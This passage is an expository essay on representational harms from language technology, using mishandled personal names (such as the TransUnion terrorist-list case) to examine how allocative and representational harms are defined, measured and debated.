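# Representational harms from language technology: essentialist categories, flattened naming customs and reinforced power structures

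## What personal names do and how language technology uses them

Language technology is software that reads, writes, translates or sorts human language. Much of it has to handle personal names, and it usually assumes that a name has a given part and a family part, has one correct spelling, lasts for life, and reveals its bearer's gender and perhaps their race. Many names break at least one of these assumptions. Critics argue that the resulting mistakes harm whole social groups as well as the person concerned. They call this representational harm, meaning harm done by the way a system depicts, labels or ignores a social group.

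In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership with his wife and father-in-law to buy a car. After the couple had picked one and agreed on terms, the dealer ran a credit check, and the salesman told Ramirez that Nissan would not sell to him because he was on "a terrorist list". TransUnion, one of the three largest credit reporting companies in the United States, had put an alert on his report. The Ninth Circuit recounts these events in its appeal ruling in the lawsuit that followed, *Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC* (2020). TransUnion's contractor had compared only his first and last names with a Treasury Department list of people barred from doing business in the country. The search returned Sergio Humberto Ramirez Aguirre, born in 1951, and Sergio Alberto Cedula Ramirez Rivera, born in the 1960s. Ramirez, whose middle initial is L., was born in 1976. Both listed men have two surnames,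 as is usual in Spanish-speaking countries, and the software evidently accepted a match on the first surname alone. Ramirez's wife bought the car in her own name, and he cancelled a family holiday abroad.

TransUnion sent the same letter about a "potential match" to 8,184 other people in the first seven months of 2011, and at trial it presented no data showing that any of its matches was correct. The Supreme Court later reversed the appeals court by five votes to four on the question of who had suffered enough to sue, according to SCOTUSblog's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*. The justices did not defend the matching, and they observed in their opinion, carried in vLex's *Transunion LLC v. Ramirez*, that thousands of law-abiding Americans happen to share a first and last name with somebody on the list.

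### The two functions of a name

Ramirez's name failed to distinguish him from two strangers, and it then placed him in a category. The anthropologist Richard Alford found that personal names across cultures have two functions, telling individuals apart and placing them in social categories. In the encyclopedia entry *Names for Children*, Alford explains that a given name distinguishes a child from other people, while a surname marks a family line. A Korean man's name traditionally identifies his lineage, his generation and then him as an individual. By Alford's count, given names convey gender in about two-thirds of societies. In the remaining third, a program that infers gender from a given name has no custom to rely on.

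The two functions can conflict, because a name marks a category only if many people share it or some feature of it, and sharing makes it less useful for identifying an individual. In late medieval England, so few saints' names were in use that people relied on nicknames to tell each other apart. The Chuukese of Micronesia, by contrast, traditionally give each child a unique name. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024), a survey of how computing researchers use names, takes the Chuukese example from Alford and also cites a count by the sociologist Sasha Weitman. In a century of first names from Israel's population registry, the names that occurred more than 100 times covered 91% of the people but made up only 2.93% of the different names. Software that handles only the common names can therefore work for most of a population and still lack nearly all of its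 different names.

John Stuart Mill called a proper name an "unmeaning mark" that identifies a person but conveys nothing about them. On that view a number would do just as well, and for several decades of the twentieth century the Canadian government issued Inuit citizens identity numbers, to be worn like dog tags, for use in dealings with the state. In *Entangled in Histories*, an introduction to the anthropology of names, Bodenhorn and vom Bruck grant that Mill's description fits some names but reject it as a general account. Names often carry information about gender, kinship, class, ethnicity and religion. They can also become detached from the identities they mark, because people change, borrow and steal them. In Yemen, for example, a woman may take a male name to act where women are otherwise not allowed to.

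### What language technology does with names

Natural language processing, or NLP, is the field that builds this software. Its best-known products are now language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. They can then answer questions, translate or hold a conversation. A model processes text as tokens, each of which may be a whole word or part of one.

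Before a program can use a name, it has to find it, a task known as named entity recognition. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) ran a tool for this task on captions and text inside images from CommonPool, a collection scraped from the web for training AI. It then searched the flagged samples for words about religion, race and sexual orientation, and found full names paired with words from each category. Some came from news stories whose subjects had probably agreed only to talk to a reporter. Finding names also requires deciding which words can be names. "Cloud", for example, is an ordinary English noun and also a name that some people in China use.

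Spelling software applies the same judgement more crudely. *I'm not a typo, so why does autocorrect keep changing my name?*, by the journalist Shah (2024), reports that autocorrect changed her first name, Dhruti, to "Dorito". The campaign she helped to launch tested 13,532 names given to children in England and Wales and found that Microsoft Word's British dictionary flagged 5,492 of them, or 41%, as possible errors. Weitman's figures suggest that the share of children with flagged names would be much smaller. Rarity does not fully explain which names were flagged. Word flagged Esmae, a name given to 2,328 girls between 2017 and 2021, but accepted Nigel, which occurred 36 times. Microsoft has since updated the dictionary, and the campaign's repeat of the test found 2% of names flagged, according to Creative Moment's *I Am Not A Typo campaign prompts Microsoft to update English (UK)*. Jayaraman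 (2024), a Microsoft product manager, had already acknowledged in *Microsoft's commitment to global inclusion in action* that marking a person's name as a mistake can be "profoundly invalidating".

Matching records, the use that led to Ramirez being flagged, means deciding whether two entries refer to the same person. A loose rule allows for misspellings but also matches different people with similar names. TransUnion's contractor at first counted "Cortez" as a match for "Cortes", and when TransUnion began to require exact matches, its false-positive rate fell from about 5% to about 0.5%. Spelling rules can't distinguish between people who have the same name. The UC Berkeley Center for Consumer Law and Economic Justice (2021), which filed a brief supporting Ramirez with two other groups, pointed out that 26 surnames covered a quarter of the Hispanic population in the 2010 US census, and that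 Hispanic surnames dominated the Treasury list. It is reasonable to infer that a disproportionate share of the false alerts were about Hispanic consumers, but the brief supports this with surname figures and doesn't count the people TransUnion flagged.

Translation systems have to keep a name, respell it in another script or replace it with an equivalent. Some NLP researchers want the translated name to preserve the gender that most people associate with the original. But Italians tend to give the names Andrea and Nicola to boys, while Germans tend to give them to girls, and many Chinese names lose their association with a gender when written in the Latin alphabet.

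Other programs guess a person's gender, race, ethnicity or culture from their name. This is called name-based inference, and it relies on a reference population, the people whose recorded names and categories the tool learned from. BISG, a well-known American method, starts with the racial make-up of people in the census who share a surname, then adjusts the odds for where the person lives. *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (2026) reports that a later version, which adds the first name, is more accurate. The paper also describes how the field moved from such tables to neural networks and now to language models. Researchers use name-based inference to count women among scientific authors, for instance, or to study social media users without surveying them.

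Researchers also use names to test language models for bias. They give a model two texts that differ only in a name, such as one common among Black Americans and one common among white Americans, and compare the outputs. This method assumes that the two names differ only in their social associations. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) undermines that assumption, using first names from Florida's voter register. It shows that names matched for race and gender can still differ in how well a model's vocabulary supports them, and that this difference affects the model's behaviour. A gap between the outputs for two names may therefore come partly from this difference in vocabulary support, so a careful test has to match names on that too.

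The newest use on this list is personalisation, where a chatbot fits its answers to the person it seems to be talking to. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) studied this by opening conversations with "My name is" and a first name. The researchers took the names from North Carolina's voter register and kept those for which at least 90% of bearers shared the same gender and ethnicity. The register records only two genders, so they used names equally common among men and women to represent non-binary people. They consulted the organisation QueerInAI about this choice and acknowledge as a weakness that many non-binary people do not have a unisex name, while many men and women do.

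### What a name may show about a person

If a program labels the name "Andrea" as "female", the label could describe any of four things that Gautam and colleagues distinguish, drawing on Keyes, May and Carrell's *You Keep Using That Word* (2021). The first is self-identification, which is what Andrea would say if asked. The second is upbringing, or whether the people around Andrea raised and treated the child as a girl. The third is self-expression, or how Andrea chooses to present to the world. The fourth is perception, or what a stranger assumes on seeing the name. All four agree for many people, so the label often looks harmless, but they can differ.

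How people perceive a name and how its bearer identifies require different evidence. A researcher can establish how a name is perceived by showing it to a sample of people, and the result holds for that sample's time and place. Only the bearer can settle their own identity. Most people did not choose their own names, so, as Weitman warned in 1981, a name is better evidence about the parents who gave it than about the child who bears it. Names that adults choose for themselves are better evidence of self-expression, but even these may not indicate a category. In one survey that Gautam and colleagues cite, half of the gender-nonconforming respondents who had changed their names had picked a gender-neutral one.

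Whether names are sound evidence depends on whether a study concerns perception or identity. A 2020 study by Saif Mohammad used first names to examine how many authors in NLP research were women and how often other researchers cited women's papers. Names are a reasonable measure for the citation question insofar as bias there would come from what readers infer from them. They are a much weaker guide to the authorship question, which is about identity. Methodologists call this a problem of construct validity, meaning how well an indicator, such as a name, measures the concept it stands for. Gautam and colleagues therefore accept research into what people or models associate with names, but reject conclusions about the gender or race of real individuals that rest on names alone.

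### The claim and its three links

Ramirez's visit to the dealership helps distinguish three kinds of harm. The refusal to sell him a car was an allocative harm, the unfair denial or unequal distribution of resources or opportunities. The false association with terrorism was a representational harm if, as the Berkeley brief argued, it reinforced a stereotype about people with names like his. If name-only matching goes wrong more often for Hispanic customers than for others, they suffer a quality-of-service harm, meaning that a system works less well for some groups. Scholars disagree about the boundary between allocative and representational harms.

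Gautam and colleagues make a broad claim about the representational kind. In their words, "the erasure of identities and the flattening of variation in naming customs" produce representational harms, among them "the reinforcement of essentialist categories and power structures". The claim takes up one sentence of a survey paper. Its authors ran no experiment to test it, they cite earlier work for the account of harm, and they say that they cannot quantify how far the problems they describe affect NLP research. It is better read as a hypothesis with three links:

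1. Systems that process names erase identities and flatten naming customs. Erasure is a failure to recognise that a group, or a meaningful difference between groups, exists. Flattening replaces real variation within a group or practice with one standard form.
2. By doing so, they present social categories as fixed. An essentialist category is a social category that people use as if it were natural, unchanging and sharply bounded.
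3. Categories presented in this way strengthen social hierarchies, the orderings that give some groups more power, status, resources or opportunities than others.

Each of these needs its own evidence. An error rate can show that a tool only ever returns "male" or "female". Finding out whether its users come to think of gender as more fixed takes an experiment on people. Showing that a hierarchy has grown firmer requires comparing the standing of groups with and without the technology, or before and after its introduction.

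The original sentence also mentions both essentialist categories and power structures, but leaves open whether the structures are reinforced through the categories. They can be reinforced in other ways. Name-only matching, for example, can put an extra burden on people with common Hispanic surnames even if nobody involved thinks of "Hispanic" as a fixed kind of person. Even strong evidence of an unequal burden therefore does not show that essentialist thinking contributed to it.

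## Allocative and representational harm: how the distinction is drawn and where it blurs

The distinction between allocative and representational harm dates from 2017, when Barocas, Crawford, Shapiro and Wallach presented *The Problem with Bias* at a conference for historians of computing. Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, took its argument to a much larger audience in a keynote at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Nearly 8,000 researchers attended the conference, according to Wired's *Artificial Intelligence Seeks an Ethical Conscience*.

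Crawford complained that most research on bias dealt only with decisions about who gets what. In the lecture, as quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias*, she said an allocative harm is "when a system allocates or withholds a certain opportunity or ...". Her example was a bank whose software keeps refusing mortgages to women. A representational harm strengthens "the subordination of some groups along the lines of identity", whether or not anyone is denied a resource. Her examples were Google Photos, which had labelled Black people as gorillas, and software that classified smiling East Asian people as blinking.

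Much of the later disagreement comes from a mismatch between these definitions. Read literally, the definition of allocative harm covers every lending decision, since any lender has to withhold money from somebody, so later authors usually add that the allocation must be unfair. The definition of representational harm depends on a consequence, the reinforcement of a group's subordination, which nobody can observe by looking at a photo label.

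### Older relatives in political philosophy

Philosophers had been arguing over a similar division for decades. In *Five Faces of Oppression*, an essay from the late 1980s, Young (2014) objects to theories that treat justice as a matter of distribution alone. One of her examples is people the labour market has no use for. Welfare relieves their poverty, but however large the payments, it also places them under officials who can override their privacy and choices, and it gives them no socially recognised way to use their abilities.

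However, neither problem is mainly about how anyone depicts welfare recipients. Young says that distribution does not capture decision-making procedures, the division of labour or culture, and of these only culture corresponds closely to representational harm. A scheme that divides harms only into allocative and representational therefore has no obvious place for some complaints about names. For instance, if a community has no say in which letters a civil registry accepts, part of its grievance is about who decides.

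Nancy Fraser's contrast between redistribution and recognition is a closer match. She set it out in *From Redistribution to Recognition?* (1995) and developed it in a lecture, *Social Justice in the Age of Identity Politics* (1996). People who call for redistribution object to injustices they trace to the economy, such as exploitation or deprivation, and want to reorganise it. People who call for recognition object to injustices in how a society represents and interprets its members, and want cultural change. Her examples of cultural injustice include "nonrecognition", being made invisible by a culture's authoritative practices, and "disrespect", routine disparagement through stereotypes. Critics of language technology now call much the same things erasure and stereotyping.

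Fraser drew the contrast to reject the choice between its two sides. Women, for example, do most unpaid care work, which is an economic injustice, and they also face trivialising depictions. But she thought the remedies for the two injustices can conflict. On the Marxist view she describes, workers do not need recognition of their difference, because the aim is to abolish the class. Remedies for misrecognition also differ, since some people want others to value a group's distinctiveness and some want to dismantle the categories that define it. Names raise the same problem. A community whose names mark gender may want a translation system to preserve the marking, while a non-binary user may want software to stop inferring gender from names.

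Binns (2017), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, introduced these debates to computer scientists as a distinction between "distributive versus representative harms". His clearest example is a state with several official languages, which may have a duty to represent each language equally whether or not individual speakers would otherwise be worse off. He also applies the distinction to word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words and that software learns from the words appearing nearby in text. If the embeddings for "woman" and "nurse" are unusually close together, no particular woman has yet lost anything, so the standard fairness tests, which compare outcomes for people or groups, have nothing to compare. Binns suggests other goals, such as representing groups equally in a ranking. But places near the top of a ranking are scarce and valuable, so even that goal is partly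 distributive.

### Three contrasts between the harms

Packt Hub's *20 lessons on bias in machine learning systems*, a detailed summary of Crawford's lecture, lists the contrasts that most people still use. Allocative harm happens at a definite moment, in discrete transactions, and is easy to quantify, whereas representational harm happens over the long term, spreads diffusely through a culture and is hard to formalise.

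Timing is a poor way to distinguish allocative from representational harm. An insulting label insults someone as soon as they see it, while an error in a credit file can go unnoticed for years before a lender acts on it. Changing what people believe about a group is the particular effect of representation that takes a long time. Allocation also has slow effects, since someone who misses out on one job has a weaker record when applying for the next.

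Counting does not cleanly separate allocative from representational harm. Anyone with access to a bank's records can compare approval rates for men and women, and no such figure exists for a group's public image. But researchers do count representations, such as the women in image results for "CEO" or the names that Microsoft Word underlines in red. The effect of these representations on people is hard to count, but so is a system's effect on allocation when it only influences a decision that someone else makes. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 17 benchmarks, or standard tests, for harmful output from language models and found that none directly measured an unequal allocation of resources or opportunities.

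A third way to draw the distinction, which works only partly, is to treat allocative harm as harm to individuals and representational harm as harm to groups. A refused loan has an identifiable victim, and an insulting generalisation can damage a group whose members never read it. But it is hard to tell whether a single refusal was unfair without comparing it with the lender's treatment of other applicants, usually group by group. And a chatbot that calls a particular man "she" wrongs him, whether or not it harms men in general.

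These contrasts describe typical cases, but none of them works as a test. The two harms still differ in that allocative harm leaves someone with less of something than they should have, while representational harm misrepresents a person or their group through a label, depiction or omission. One event can cause both.

### Which harms researchers have studied

*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) used the distinction to sort 146 papers on "bias" in systems that process written language. It classified each paper twice, first by the harm stated as its motivation and then by the harm its proposed technique could measure or reduce.

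| Category | Papers by motivation | Papers by technique |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair allocation | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Other representational harms | 52 | 43 |
| Doubtful links between system behaviour and a group's typical language | 47 | 42 |
| Vague or unstated | 23 | 0 |
| Surveys and frameworks | 20 | 20 |

The columns add up to more than 146 because a paper could fall under several headings. The top row is the most telling, with 30 papers that appealed to unfair allocation and only four that offered a way to measure or reduce it. About 16% of the papers named a representational harm alongside a more distant allocational one. For stereotyping, the allocational harm was usually an imagined effect on CV screening. Many of these papers used that effect to justify their choice of topic but didn't measure it.

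Five years later, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) reviewed 791 measures from 257 papers on the ethics of AI in *Measuring What Matters*. They linked 198 of the measures (25%) to allocative harm, 104 (13%) to representational harm and 53 (7%) to quality-of-service harm. The rest concerned other harms, such as loss of privacy or heavy energy use. The field's earlier preoccupation with stereotypes seems at first to have reversed, since nearly twice as many measures concerned allocation as representation.

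That conclusion would be wrong because the 2025 review covers AI well beyond language systems, including loan and sentencing tools, where allocation is the obvious worry. It also counts measures, whereas the earlier survey counted papers, and its main search began in 2017, so the two periods overlap. Some measures could have gone under either heading, because the same comparison of error rates between groups can be evidence of unfair allocation or of a reinforced hierarchy. Rismani and colleagues followed the original paper's framing.

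More importantly, the two reviews agree that measurement is far removed from actual harm. Rismani and colleagues found no case in which researchers had measured one component, such as a model or a dataset, and empirically traced that measurement to a harm that users later experienced. None of the 104 measures of representational harm assessed how people interact with a system's output.

### Enacting a hierarchy and entrenching it

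Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, draw the distinction more exactly, starting from the philosopher J. L. Austin's account of what people do by speaking. "Can you pass the salt?" is a string of words, makes a request, and has effects, such as someone passing the salt. Corvi and colleagues analyze the output of language systems in the same three ways and locate harm in the effects.

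On this account, both kinds of harm involve social hierarchies. An allocative harm *enacts* a hierarchy by distributing power, status, privileges, resources or opportunities in line with it, as when software turns down a disproportionate share of women for loans. A representational harm *entrenches* a hierarchy, as when a chatbot tells its users that women are bad with money.

On this account, an output can bring a hierarchy to mind without entrenching it, as with the statement that gay people may face discrimination at work. To entrench the hierarchy, the output must also present the ranking as right, give a reason for it, encourage people to act on it, or be an attempt to change its make-up, for instance by denying that bisexuality exists. A registration form that offers only "male" and "female" arguably belongs with that last example, if a menu can count as a statement.

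This scheme partly reverses Crawford's contrast in timing. Corvi and colleagues hold that a system entrenches a hierarchy as soon as its output reproduces a picture of the world that contains it. Allocation may come later, particularly if a human reviewer makes the final decision. They treat changes in people's beliefs as a possible further effect.

This move makes entrenchment too easy to establish. A stereotype would entrench a hierarchy by definition, even if only one user read it in a private chat and laughed at it. The broader claim that mishandling names strengthens hierarchies is more interesting if it means that a group's standing becomes worse or harder to change, but classifying outputs cannot show that this happens.

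Quality-of-service harm goes with allocation in their scheme. A tool that works badly for a group gives its members less of a useful thing, and the unequal distribution usually happens in the output itself. Other researchers place it elsewhere:

- Blodgett and colleagues filed differences in performance under "other representational harms", which enlarges that row of their table.
- *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), the taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues that the 2025 review used, gives quality of service a category of its own.
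- Rauh and colleagues also add a third category, "capability fairness". Since tests seldom capture real-world outcomes, they let gaps in performance stand in for them.

A program's failure to recognise Yoruba names as names would count as a representational harm, a separate kind of harm, or something close to an allocative harm, depending on the classification scheme. This makes totals from different reviews hard to compare.

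The new boundary also leaves some overlap. Corvi and colleagues count status and power among the things that enactment distributes, and they say that demeaning language disempowers its targets. Read literally, their definitions imply that a demeaning sentence enacts a hierarchy as well as entrenching it. Limiting enactment to goods that a decision gives or refuses to identifiable people would remove this overlap and fit their own examples, which are jobs, mortgages and physical freedom.

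### Four test cases

Suppose a lender's software wrongly marks an applicant as a credit risk, but a loan officer approves her on the usual terms. She gets the loan, so there is no allocative harm unless the label stays on file and counts against her later. Representational harm requires a link to a group. Corvi and colleagues discuss the sentence "Sally is terrible at math", which they decline to call a stereotype about women because it refers only to Sally, who may not be a woman or even a human being. They call this a "harm of individual characterization". A risk flag with no link to a group belongs in the same category. The case for representational harm is much stronger if the software flagged the applicant because her name is common in a minority group, and the officer learns to associate such names with risk.

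The US Supreme Court considered a similar case when it ruled on TransUnion's false terrorist alerts. TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of the people concerned to businesses. The Court held that these people had suffered a real injury, which it compared to defamation, and did not require each of them to show a lost sale or loan. The other 6,332 could not claim damages for their false alerts, because the company had kept those in its own files rather than sending them to a third party.

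A woman applies online for a benefit, but the form rejects her surname as invalid and her claim lapses. Her loss of money is an allocative harm. The form also works worse for people with names like hers, and it treats a real name as an error, which fits Fraser's description of nonrecognition. One line of code causes all three harms, but fixing some of them can leave others in place. If a clerk pays the claim by hand, the woman gets her money, but the website still rejects her name. If the programmers correct the rule but nobody reopens old claims, she remains unpaid even though the form now accepts her name.

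In this case, an assumption about which characters can appear in a name blocks the payment directly, without changing anyone's beliefs. The programmer who wrote it may never have thought about any group. This also complicates the usual account of causes, because researchers who describe representational harm as "upstream" of allocative harm generally have in mind a stereotype that changes what an employer or lender believes.

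Suppose a program ranks CVs, and its scores change when the name at the top changes. If a recruiter interviews the top ten, the allocative harm is the same whether or not anyone sees the scores, because candidates still lose interviews. If the company instead runs the program as a trial and deletes the results, no one loses an opportunity or sees a depiction of anybody. The trial still involves representational harm if that harm consists in what a system does, but not if it consists in damage to what people think and feel. Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, want definitions to include such damage.

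The entrenchment account does not clearly settle this case. Corvi and colleagues tie the meaning of an output to how a person takes it up, and no one reads a deleted score. But they also say that entrenchment happens when the system generates the output. The case is easier to describe in the safety engineering terms that Rismani and colleagues borrow, in which a *hazard* is a condition that could lead to harm and a *harm* is something people actually undergo. The trial revealed a hazard. A company that found it would have good reason to fix the program without having to claim that anyone had already been harmed.

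**A translation that assigns a gender.** Turkish has one pronoun for "he", "she" and singular "they", so a system translating into English has to choose. Crawford used Google Translate's choices as an example of stereotyping. Of the four cases, this is probably the purest example of representational harm, since the translation doesn't allocate any resource or opportunity. It can still do harm in two ways. If the sentence is about a real doctor and the pronoun is incorrect, that single error misgenders the person. Harm to a group depends on the pattern across many outputs. Rauh and colleagues observe that "he was a doctor" is harmless in itself, but that a model that makes doctors male far more often than any other gender may do harm in aggregate.

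Gender bias in translation can also affect quality of service. One of the papers that Blodgett and colleagues surveyed reported better translations for sentences about men and for sentences with stereotypical gender roles. Whether a mistranslation causes only representational harm also depends on where the sentence appears. In a medical file or an asylum statement, a wrong pronoun can make two documents appear to describe different people, and somebody may lose treatment or protection as a result.

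### Whether representational harm matters only through allocation

Many papers in the 2020 survey justified studying stereotypes by citing the risk that someone might lose a job. A sceptic could accept that justification and argue that a bad depiction matters only if it eventually deprives someone of a resource or an opportunity.

One argument for this view draws on the orthodox Marxist account that Fraser describes, in which contempt for workers grows out of exploitation and helps to justify it, so the remedy is to end the exploitation. By analogy, if people with Hispanic surnames had the same access to credit as everyone else, a clumsy alert about a surname would be little more than a nuisance. Fraser accepts the account for class, at least as an idealised case, but not for every group. Gay men and lesbians face a culture that treats their sexuality as deviant, and redistributing income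 would not obviously change that.

Others think that representational harm mostly causes allocative harm, rather than the reverse. According to Packt Hub's summary, Crawford places representation at the root of allocative harm. Binns cites a philosophical version of this view, in which every dispute over wealth comes down to how society values particular groups or traits. There is little evidence for such a general claim. *Fairness in representation* (2019) expresses stereotyping mathematically and shows how it can lead to allocative harms later in a machine-learning pipeline, but this formal result does not establish how often that happens in real systems. Crawford's own example was Latanya Sweeney's 2013 finding that searching for "Black-sounding" names brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. Sweeney argued that employers who saw them might turn applicants away. That is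 plausible, but it does not establish how many jobs, if any, were lost. The rejected benefit claim also shows that allocation can go wrong without any contempt.

The distinction also blurs if resources include immaterial goods. Lundgard (2020), in *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, points out that researchers often treat fairness as a problem of allocating resources, and that some of them draw on the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls's list of goods includes rights, liberties and the social bases of self-respect. Under this broader definition, a system that keeps getting one group's names wrong gives its members a smaller share of the social bases of self-respect, so the representational harm is also allocative.

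Lundgard reports an objection from philosophers who instead measure justice by what people are able to do and be. They argue that some disadvantages lie in the relations between people, so a list of what each person holds will miss them. Two colleagues can have the same salary and the same rights while only one of them regularly has to justify her name to clerks. The widened argument also helps the sceptic less than it seems to, because once respect counts as a resource, the claim that only resources matter no longer excludes complaints about disrespect.

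The most direct argument against counting purely representational harms is that they can be hard to prove. A lost loan leaves a record, but if a depiction changes nobody's prospects, it can be difficult to say what the harm was. The best reply is that people have interests beyond their prospects. Distress at repeated misgendering is bad for the person who feels it even if their salary never changes, and researchers can ask people about it. It is reasonable to ask for evidence, but it should be evidence of the harm being claimed, which in this case is the distress.

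Blodgett and colleagues recommend treating representational harms as "harmful in their own right". This can mean that a depiction can do damage without affecting any single hiring decision, or, more strongly, that it is harmful whatever its effects. They argue that language helps to maintain social hierarchies, citing work on how group labels convey a group's rank and on how stereotypes of Black women have served to justify the women's oppression. This supports only the weaker reading, because maintaining a hierarchy is itself an effect. Binns's example of official languages comes closer to the stronger one, since the duty there applies even if nobody has shown a loss.

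The view that representational harms matter only through their effects on allocation therefore seems too narrow. It rightly implies, though, that a study claiming a stereotype matters because it leads to lost jobs should measure lost jobs.

### What the law covers

Anti-discrimination law deals mainly with allocation. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers employment and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers lending. Title VII also lets people challenge practices that unintentionally disadvantage a group, which is the most likely complaint against a CV ranker. In April 2025, however, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, which leaves more of the enforcement to private lawsuits. The European Union's AI Act, which takes effect in stages, classes as high-risk many of the systems that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness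 or help decide eligibility for public benefits. The Act might not cover the web form, because a fixed rule about permitted characters is probably too simple to count as AI.

The law covers representation more narrowly. Demeaning treatment at work can amount to harassment. A false statement about a person can be defamatory, and European data protection law lets people have inaccurate records about themselves corrected even if the error cost them no money. These rules mostly protect identifiable people. They would help a doctor whose file gives the wrong gender, but they give women in general no obvious claim against a translation system that repeatedly refers to doctors as men.

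## What makes a representation harmful: three accounts

If a translation program calls a female doctor "he", most researchers in the field would agree that she has reason to complain. They disagree about what the harm is. Some identify it by what the system did, such as stereotyping or ignoring a group. Others identify it by a change in what someone thinks or feels. A third view is that the system does harm by strengthening a social hierarchy. Each account requires different evidence, so a claim of harm can be well supported on one account and unsupported on another.

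### Harm as a kind of behaviour

The most common approach is to list the kinds of output that do harm. The list in Su Lin Blodgett's 2021 doctoral thesis, as Corvi and colleagues quote it, includes stereotyping, denigration, erasure and alienation ("a denial of the relevance of socially meaningful categories").

Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, adapted this approach to image tagging, in which software attaches words to pictures so that people can search them or hear them described. They distinguish four harms:

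- **Reifying** a group means treating it as natural, fixed or objective. A program that sorts faces into "male" and "female" assumes that there are two genders and that both are visible.
- **Stereotyping** applies an overgeneralised belief, as when software tags female doctors as nurses.
- **Demeaning** a group suggests that its members deserve less respect. Tagging a religious group's wedding clothes as "costume" does this.
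- **Erasing** a group means failing to recognise it or its relevance. One example is software that tags a suffragist march only as "people", "walking" and "street".

Katzman and colleagues define representational harms as harms to the standing of a whole group. They treat the denial of self-identification separately because imposing a category on someone without their involvement harms that individual. But a pattern of such impositions can cause all four group harms. For example, if the tags leave out non-binary people, the software erases them as a group.

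A developer can look for these behaviours without surveying anyone, which is a large practical advantage. The measurements still need interpretation, because each type of method can provide evidence of any of the four harms. Katzman and colleagues show this for five families of existing methods, such as comparing error rates or altering a picture to see whether its tags change. Remedies can conflict too. Removing gender tags avoids reifying gender, but it may erase people for whom recognition matters. Katzman and colleagues suggest that a social media company might reasonably remove tags that a developer of image descriptions for blind users would keep.

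It is also unclear who should decide what goes on the list. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, asked 80 people in the United States which everyday objects Americans stereotypically associate with men or women. Only 13 of 80 objects, including handbags and ties, seemed stereotypical to more than half of the respondents shown them. Nobody chose keyboards, although earlier researchers had treated software that wrongly detected keyboards in photos of men as reproducing a stereotype.

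Devinney (2025) makes a more basic objection in *Power(ful) Associations*, that lists of associations leave out power. One widely used test set includes a sentence comparing girls with boys, and treats "soft" as the stereotypical completion and "determined" as the anti-stereotypical one. Devinney argues that "determined" can be a stereotype too, because it may imply that girls have to strive for what boys have naturally. "Soft" is also a stereotype mainly of white and East Asian women, while a common stereotype of Black women denies them softness. On this view, no one can tell whether an association is harmful without knowing how it helps to keep a group subordinate.

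Katzman and colleagues partly agree. They count the four behaviours as harmful because the behaviours cast groups as inferior and keep them in subordinate positions. Their list therefore depends on a claim about effects that nobody can confirm by inspecting outputs.

### Harm as a change in people's minds

Chien and Danks call most existing definitions "behaviorist" because they refer to observable behaviour and leave out what people experience. In their view, the harm is a change in someone's thoughts, feelings or emotions that could leave a person worse off. A demeaning output and the discrimination that may follow it are at most evidence of that harm.

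Psychologists already measure many such changes, so Chien and Danks propose borrowing their questionnaires. Their suggestions include the following:

| Change | Example | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Considering fewer options | Men rule out nursing as a career | Decision Regret Scale |
| More stress | Someone neglects their own needs while trying to defy a racial stereotype | Talbieh Brief Distress Inventory |
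| More social anxiety | Someone avoids situations in which they might confirm a stereotype | Social Phobia Inventory |
| Conflict within a group | Members reject someone who departs from the group's norms | Perceived Cohesion Scale |

They illustrate the method with a conversation in which a user asks ChatGPT about famous footballers and its first answer associates stardom with men. The user gets the information, so there is no obvious allocative harm. But a girl who plays football might think less of her own ability after reading the answer, and a four-item questionnaire on perceived competence could detect that.

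Chien and Danks acknowledge that these harms are hard to measure. A self-esteem scale doesn't measure the anxiety or depression that may follow a loss of self-esteem. Researchers would have to question people before and after a conversation without knowing in advance what it would cover, and some effects might take years to appear. Constant surveys would also annoy users and bias the results. Chien and Danks expect that developers will often have to infer psychological changes from changes in behaviour.

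In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, whom many Koreans regard as less able than people from prestigious universities in the capital. The participants tried to make chatbots produce stereotypes about people like themselves. Before and after, they completed questionnaires on their mood, self-esteem, regard for their group and awareness of stigma. They experienced stress and negative thoughts about their group identity, but also a stronger sense of agency, because they saw themselves as protecting others. The study had no comparison group, and people who deliberately provoke insults may react differently from people who come across them by accident.

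The definition has two weaknesses. It describes a representational harm as a mental change that might result in harm, so it needs some prior idea of what harm is. It also requires a change, which means it doesn't count repeating an insult as a representational harm if people are so used to the insult that hearing it again alters nothing.

### Harm as the entrenchment of a hierarchy

For Corvi and colleagues, the harm is the entrenchment of a social hierarchy. They analyse three aspects of speech, using Austin's terms: *locution* for the words, *illocution* for what someone does in saying them, and *perlocution* for the effect on the world. They also distinguish an *illocutionary effect*, which follows from the speech act as a matter of language. For example, once a diner has asked for the salt, the hearer has received a request, even if no one passes the salt.

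Software has no intentions, so Corvi and colleagues base the illocution of an output on how a human reader understands it. They call this understanding *uptake*. Stereotyping, demeaning and erasing are types of illocution, and entrenchment is their perlocutionary effect. They define the three types as follows:

- A **stereotyping** output presents the members of a group as similar to one another and different from outsiders, and treats some trait as a mark of genuine membership. Their example is the claim that gay men are not very masculine.
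- A **demeaning** output disempowers a group by presenting it as different, without making any trait a test of membership. Calling bisexual people "messed up" is their example.
- An **erasing** output disempowers a group by making a hierarchy look simpler or more uniform than it is, for instance by treating two distinct groups as basically the same.

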